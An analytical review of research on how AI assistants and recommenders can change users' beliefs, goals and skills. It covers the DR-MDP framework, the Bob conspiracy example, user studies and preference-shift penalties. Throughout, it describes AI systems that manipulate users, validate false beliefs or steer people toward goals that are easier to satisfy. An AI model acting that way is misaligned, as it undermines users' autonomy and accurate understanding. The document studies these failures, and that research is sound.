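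An assistant can also reduce what people can do without it, even if every answer it gives is correct. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had people solve fraction problems, some with an AI that supplied answers on request, and then removed the AI without warning. On the next three problems, people who had used the AI solved 71%, compared with 77% for those who had worked alone. An earlier version of the experiment produced a much wider gap, 57% against 74%, but its screening probably left more weak students in the AI group.

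The loss was concentrated among the 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. People chose how to use the AI, so existing differences between the groups may explain part of this gap.

Liu's team is one of the few to have measured unaided ability directly, but it did so only a few minutes after the help ended. Participants' pay didn't depend on correct answers, so they may have lost patience more than skill. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews this and similar experiments and concludes that they don't by themselves establish a lasting loss of skill. It also cites an experiment that detected no later decline.

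Even a lasting loss might not matter. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation, and doesn't count this as disempowering because people don't need the lost skill to see the world accurately or act on their values. That seems right as long as the replacement keeps working and doesn't mislead people. But someone whose AI assistant has its own aims could also use the old skill to check what the assistant says.

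### What happens in ordinary conversations

*Who's in Charge?* offers the best evidence of how often AI influence goes wrong in practice. It used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. It found a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality in 0.076% of the conversations, for example because Claude agreed that the user was the target of a conspiracy. In 0.048%, there were signs that the user had adopted a false belief. In 0.018%, there were signs that the user had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had written and then regretting it.

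At 100 million conversations a day, those last two rates would mean about 48,000 and 18,000 cases daily. The true numbers could be higher, because many people never return to tell the assistant what happened. These estimates could also overstate the assistant's effect, because nobody knows how many of these users would have believed the same thing or sent an equally regrettable message without it.

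The risk also varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk to the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, compared with less than 1% in software development. The assistant seldom invented anything, and more often agreed with what users already suspected or gave a verdict on a partner or relative when asked. These users gave the assistant the kind of opening that a political persuader has to wait for.

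User ratings wouldn't reliably reveal the harm. Users gave a higher share of positive ratings than average to conversations in which they adopted false beliefs, and a lower share to those in which they regretted their actions. People can complain about a message they regret sending, but they don't notice that a belief they still hold is false.

The researchers say they measured outcomes, not capacities. Someone who sends an insincere apology written by an assistant could still have written a sincere one. The figures are therefore closer to a measure of how well things turn out by a person's own values than of what people are able to do.

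*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) scored how 25 AI assistants responded to 3,000 simulated requests each. It covered six kinds of behaviour that should help people stay in charge, such as correcting misinformation and leaving important decisions to the user. Average scores ranged from 24% for asking clarifying questions to 42% for respecting the user's values. Stronger models have since replaced the newest ones tested, such as GPT-5.

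To test whether models respect people's values, the researchers invented users who cared more about something odd, such as palindromes, than about money. A model lost marks for steering them towards the money. Anthropic's models scored highest across the six behaviours but lowest on this one, so a model can score well overall and still tend to push people towards conventional goals. The benchmark covers only single replies, and the users can't act on them, so it can't show whether an assistant that refuses to make a decision for someone prompts them to think it through or leaves them stuck.

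### Small effects on many people

A small average loss can hide a large loss for a few people. In a month-long randomized trial, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that people who discussed emotional issues with AI had emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than people who discussed politics. That difference could come from a tiny loss for everyone, or from a loss of three standard deviations for one person in 50 and no change for the rest.

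Small effects can also add up when people decide something together. Suppose a third of voters use a chatbot that raises each user's chance of supporting a proposal by 1 percentage point, the estimate from the covert experiment. Support rises by a third of a point, enough to pass a proposal that would otherwise have lost by 50.3% to 49.7%. Individual voters' mistakes partly cancel out, but a chatbot with one instruction pushes all its users the same way. Each conversation has almost no chance of deciding the vote, so a penalty calculated separately for each conversation would be tiny.

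Current evidence seems to give little reason to worry about covert political persuasion by general-purpose chatbots. The effect is small, it fades, and outsiders can look for it by comparing a chatbot's answers over time. Advice that people request for their own decisions is more worrying, especially when they can't check it. Nobody has yet tracked people over months to measure what they lose by taking such advice.

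Total harm depends on how often an assistant misleads or presses people, how much they lose each time, and how long the loss lasts. *Who's in Charge?* estimates how often this happens with one assistant, the film experiments estimate how much people lose in an artificial task, and the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues estimates how long effects on opinions last. Multiplying these estimates would be meaningless because they concern different harms.

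A trial could measure how AI influence affects what people can achieve by assigning them goals. Researchers could ask participants to choose between two phone contracts, paying a random half for picking the one with the lower monthly bill and the other half for picking the one with more data. Each person would choose alone or with an assistant that was honest, lied about the contracts or pressed everyone towards the same one. As in Ana's case, lies should reduce what both halves earn, while pressure should reduce earnings only for the half whose goal calls for the other contract. Repeating the choice a month later without the assistant would show whether people had lost the ability to compare contracts themselves. The trial couldn't detect goal change, because the payments fix what people want.

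## Which goals should count when the AI can change them?

A penalty for changing Ana's goals has to judge the change by some goal, and the two obvious choices, her original goal and her new one, give different results. If the assistant's message leaves her wanting B, she gets the project she now wants 95% of the time. Judged by her original goal, the same message cuts her chance of success to 14%. Harms compared people's values with those they would have had if the AI did nothing, but other reference goals are possible.

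The same question arises without AI. *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, a philosophy blog post, discusses which values should guide someone who is deciding whether to have a child and expects parenthood to change what they value. A prospective parent can make that decision personally, but the designers of an AI have to choose in advance whose approval it should seek. It may then be easier for the AI to change what those people approve of than to do what they would already approve of.

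### A reward function that can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the problem a mathematical form, which they call a dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. Ordinary reinforcement learning has one fixed reward function. A DR-MDP has a family of them, and the AI's actions can move a person from one to another:

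- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the chance that action a, taken in state s when the person is in cognitive state θ, leads to state s′ and cognitive state θ′.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the reward that a person in cognitive state θ would give to that step.

Designers can evaluate any step using any θ, including one that the person abandoned years ago or never had, so their objective has to specify which θ to use for each step.

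A person's cognitive state, θ, includes everything that affects their evaluations, so misinformation can change it, and so can a change in goals. Carroll and colleagues think it would usually be odd to say that someone's reward function has changed because they have just eaten breakfast and don't want another. But current methods for learning rewards from human feedback don't reliably separate appetites and beliefs from goals.

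Their main example is Bob, whose AI can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing turns him back. The two versions of Bob score the AI's actions as follows:

| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

### Candidate objectives

Suppose the AI's objective scores each step by Bob's goals at that moment. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximize clicks do roughly this, because people click on what they like at the time. Over three steps, doing nothing scores 30. Showing conspiracy theories scores −100 and then 100 twice, totaling 100, so the AI converts him. Over two steps, it would leave him alone, because converting him would score 0 and doing nothing would score 20.

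Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for people with two possible reward functions and a one-way change between them. If the best average reward after the change is higher than any average without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will cause the change. Limiting the AI to planning one step ahead doesn't reliably solve the problem. In another of their examples, clickbait gets a better immediate response than ordinary news but leaves the user disillusioned. An AI that plans one step ahead always chooses clickbait, while one that plans further ahead avoids it.

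Judging everything by a person's final goals gives the AI even more reason to convert Bob. A single step is enough, because the new Bob scores his own conversion at 100 and the old Bob's −100 never counts. This objective still has some appeal, because people often understand their lives better in hindsight. Carroll and colleagues compare it with the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings, where the rater judges a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

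Ana's assistant would have the same motive even without a reward for B. Suppose A fails one time in five after she picks it, while B never does. Silence then scores 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 and the goal-change message scores about 0.93, judged by the goal she ends up with. The assistant would therefore persuade her to want the project that is easier to deliver.

Using people's initial goals seems safer, since the AI can't improve its score by changing those goals. The AI leaves Bob alone if he has no interest in conspiracy theories at the start, but if he is already a conspiracy theorist, it keeps him one and draws him back if he loses interest. *The Value Change Problem*, a sequence of posts on the Alignment Forum, treats this as a failure too, arguing that AI should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones.

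An AI that serves someone's initial goals may have to change those goals to achieve them. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but always drinks one less than he aims for. The AI can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and drinks two, which meets his original goal. But his rating of his situation falls from −1 to −5, because he is now anxious and short of his new target.

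One compromise is to use the goals people would have had without the AI, and path-specific objectives use a similar standard. A similar case, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is also a problem for this compromise. A man named Derek most wants to be a poet, but he does nothing about it and would hate the life if he tried it. Without the AI he would still have this ambition, so an AI judged by it pushes him into poetry and keeps him there.

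Designers could require that people's goals develop exactly as they would have without the AI. This rule protects Derek, but in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples the only policy it allows is doing nothing. It also rules out an AI tutor or therapist meant to help people change.

Designers might instead decide which goal is the right one in each setting. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI fitness trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want. Once she has exercised, she wants the nudges, even for times when she is tired. Many people who object to converting Bob would accept nudging Diana, but her scores are the same as his: 10 and −100 before the change, −100 and 100 after it. A formula that uses only these scores and the effects of the actions must therefore either nudge Diana and convert Bob, or leave both alone.

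The most cautious candidate, ParetoUD, counts every goal the person could come to have. The AI's policy must be at least as good as inaction for each of those goals. Among the policies that meet this requirement, the AI chooses one that can't be made better for one goal without making it worse for another. For Bob and Diana, only inaction meets the requirement.

This resembles Turner's non-obstruction but can be much stricter. Non-obstruction depends on how well Ana would do if she wanted B and acted on it. ParetoUD instead applies both goals to the events that would actually follow. If the assistant stops Ana from picking B by mistake, the chance of B falls from 0.05 to zero. ParetoUD forbids even this help, because she could have come to want B.

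Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives they compared either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. Their examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often, or that every other objective would fail too. The failures also depend on the scores used. For example, if the converted Bob valued conspiracy theories at only 5, an AI judged by his current goals would leave him alone. The comparison between Bob and Diana is the most general part of the case because it applies to any formula based on the same limited information. Designers could avoid this problem by recording more about how a person's goals changed.

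### A recommender judged by three sets of preferences

Two years earlier, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* had tried a practical compromise, using several sets of reference goals at once. The researchers had to predict how a new recommender would change its users before anyone deployed it. They trained a neural network on simulated users' histories, each containing ten lists of items and the user's choice from each list. The network estimated the user's next preferences, and an assumed rule for how people choose was used to predict the next choice from that estimate. Training adjusted the network until its predictions fitted the recorded choices.

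To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers simulated a user's choice from its first list, added that choice to the history, re-estimated the user's preferences and repeated the process. The network predicted these almost as well as a calculation that used the simulation's true rules for how preferences change.

The researchers treated large departures from two kinds of "safe shift" as suspect, rather than trying to define a bad change. One safe shift was no change, and the other was natural change, which they approximated by recommending items at random. Even random recommendations moved the simulated users' preferences, though in the opposite direction from the ordinary recommenders.

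The penalized recommender gave equal weight to how well its items suited users' current preferences and how well they suited the preferences users would have had under each safe shift. The table gives the scores for the recommenders when trained directly on the simulated users.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
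| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Short-sighted, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender satisfied the preferences users had after it changed them, but its choices would have had slightly negative value under their original preferences. The penalty corrected this and reduced engagement by about 30%. The researchers consider that reduction slight, though it might matter to a company that sells advertising.

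The three scores added up to 6.33 without the penalty and 16.05 with it. The penalized recommender was trained to maximize that sum, so the increase is less impressive than it looks. Users' preferences also stayed visibly closer to where they began, which is better evidence that the penalty worked. The penalty still worked when the recommender trained only on the network's imitation of users, raising the sum from 3.36 to 15.52.

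The network overestimated the unpenalized recommender's sum as 8.91 instead of 6.33. It still ranked the recommenders correctly, so designers could use it to choose between them, but they would have less reason to trust it for judging whether a particular recommender was safe. The researchers also acknowledge that "preferences" here means momentary inclinations, which may not capture what people want in the long term.

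Some later work looks at what users can do for themselves. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, model people who know that content influences them and consume less of it. In their model, this can prevent or limit unwanted changes in opinion while users still benefit from the platform. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) cites surveys in which users reported choosing content strategically, and a theory that opinions return to a baseline after temporary changes. This approach lets users decide which preferences to protect, but they have to notice the influence. Most people in Sabour and colleagues' trial described the assistant that was secretly steering them as helpful.

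*Constructive Alignment* builds on the DR-MDP framework but considers ParetoUD too conservative. It proposes an AI that would try to improve a person's well-being within several limits, including the budget for preference change. One limit requires that the person, judging by their final preferences, endorse what happened. Another forbids the AI from increasing factual errors in the beliefs that shape those preferences. The paper leaves open how to measure most of these things and how strict the limits should be, and it reports no experiment. It also acknowledges that comparing the AI's effects with what would happen without intervention isn't enough when people's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination.

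### Marks of an acceptable change

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that designers need to understand why a person's moral preferences changed before deciding whether an AI should follow the change. An AI has more reason to follow a preference formed through deliberation than random variation in the person's answers. Several criteria might help identify acceptable changes, but each misclassifies some cases.

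Consent is the most familiar answer, but it isn't always enough. If Ana's office has already committed to B and she asks the assistant to help her come to like it, the change seems fine. But Carroll and colleagues open their paper with Alice, who asks an AI to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. She has consented to both policies, so consent alone can't settle which one the AI should follow.

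Consent can also result from manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) notes the common view that manipulation makes consent invalid, so designers would need to recognize manipulation before they could rely on consent. Influence without consent may also sometimes be justified. In one of the entry's examples, a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner is tempted to return, and a friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. According to the entry, this is plausibly not wrong on balance, though an honest method would have been better.

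If the test is whether a person endorses a goal on reflection, the changed person gets to decide. Bob endorses his conversion once he has been converted, so it passes. The test is also biased towards whatever has already happened. *Constructive Alignment* reviews evidence that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially when their original preference was weak. If an assistant pressed Ana into choosing B, she might be glad of it a month later.

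Philosophers call a preference adaptive if someone has fitted it to what they can get, like the fox in Aesop's fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Suppose the assistant quietly gets A cancelled and Ana then loses interest in it. She is sincerely content with B, but that hardly justifies what the assistant did.

Adaptive preferences are equally a problem for relying on people's original goals. A clerk may never have wanted promotion because her firm never promoted women. If an assistant tells her that the firm now does, and she starts to want promotion, a penalty based on her original goals would count the change in her goals as harm.

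Testing for true information works better in both of these cases, because the assistant informs the clerk and hides something from Ana. The test fails when people are persuaded by how the information is presented. The encyclopedia cites evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% survive than if they hear that 10% die. Both statements are true, and the patient's estimate of the risk is accurate either way. The limit on factual error in *Constructive Alignment* would therefore allow a surgeon to choose the wording that gets the answer he or she wants. The limit could rule out telling Ana only the facts in favour of B, if this made her beliefs about the projects less accurate overall.

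Influence can also be acceptable without providing information. A smoker may learn nothing new from graphic pictures of diseased lungs, but according to the encyclopedia, such pictures aren't obviously manipulative. A novel can change what readers care about by describing events that never happened.

The remaining mark is whether the outcome still depends on what the person wanted. Suppose 100 people want A, 60 of them to save money and 40 out of loyalty to the colleague who proposed it. Accurate accounts then show that B would save more. An honest assistant might persuade 55 of the savers and two of the loyal people to switch to B. A flattering assistant might also persuade 57 people, but with 34 savers and 23 loyal people, about the same proportion of each group. Harms's similarity term would give both assistants the same score, but comparing the share of each group that switched distinguishes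 them.

This comparison uses people's reasons for wanting a project as the reference goals, instead of the project itself. It can still give the wrong answer. If the contractor for project A went bankrupt, an honest assistant might change all 100 people's minds, and the result would look like pressure. Swapped labels can pass, since the outcome still depends on what Ana wants. A test of whether she succeeds would catch the swap but not flattery that fits each user, because an assistant that agrees with whatever people already suspect produces outcomes that depend closely on what they brought to the conversation.

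Requiring all four marks would protect Bob, since he never agreed to his conversion. It would also stop Diana's trainer, unless she had agreed to the nudges on a day when she had more energy. Asking people beforehand what kinds of influence they accept seems more workable than asking which goals they should end up with. Carroll and colleagues suggest something similar, letting reward functions score the change from one set of goals to another. Ana could then say that accurate accounts may change her mind but flattery may not, without predicting which project she will want. The assistant would still have to recognize flattery, and over a long relationship it could change which kinds of influence Ana accepts.
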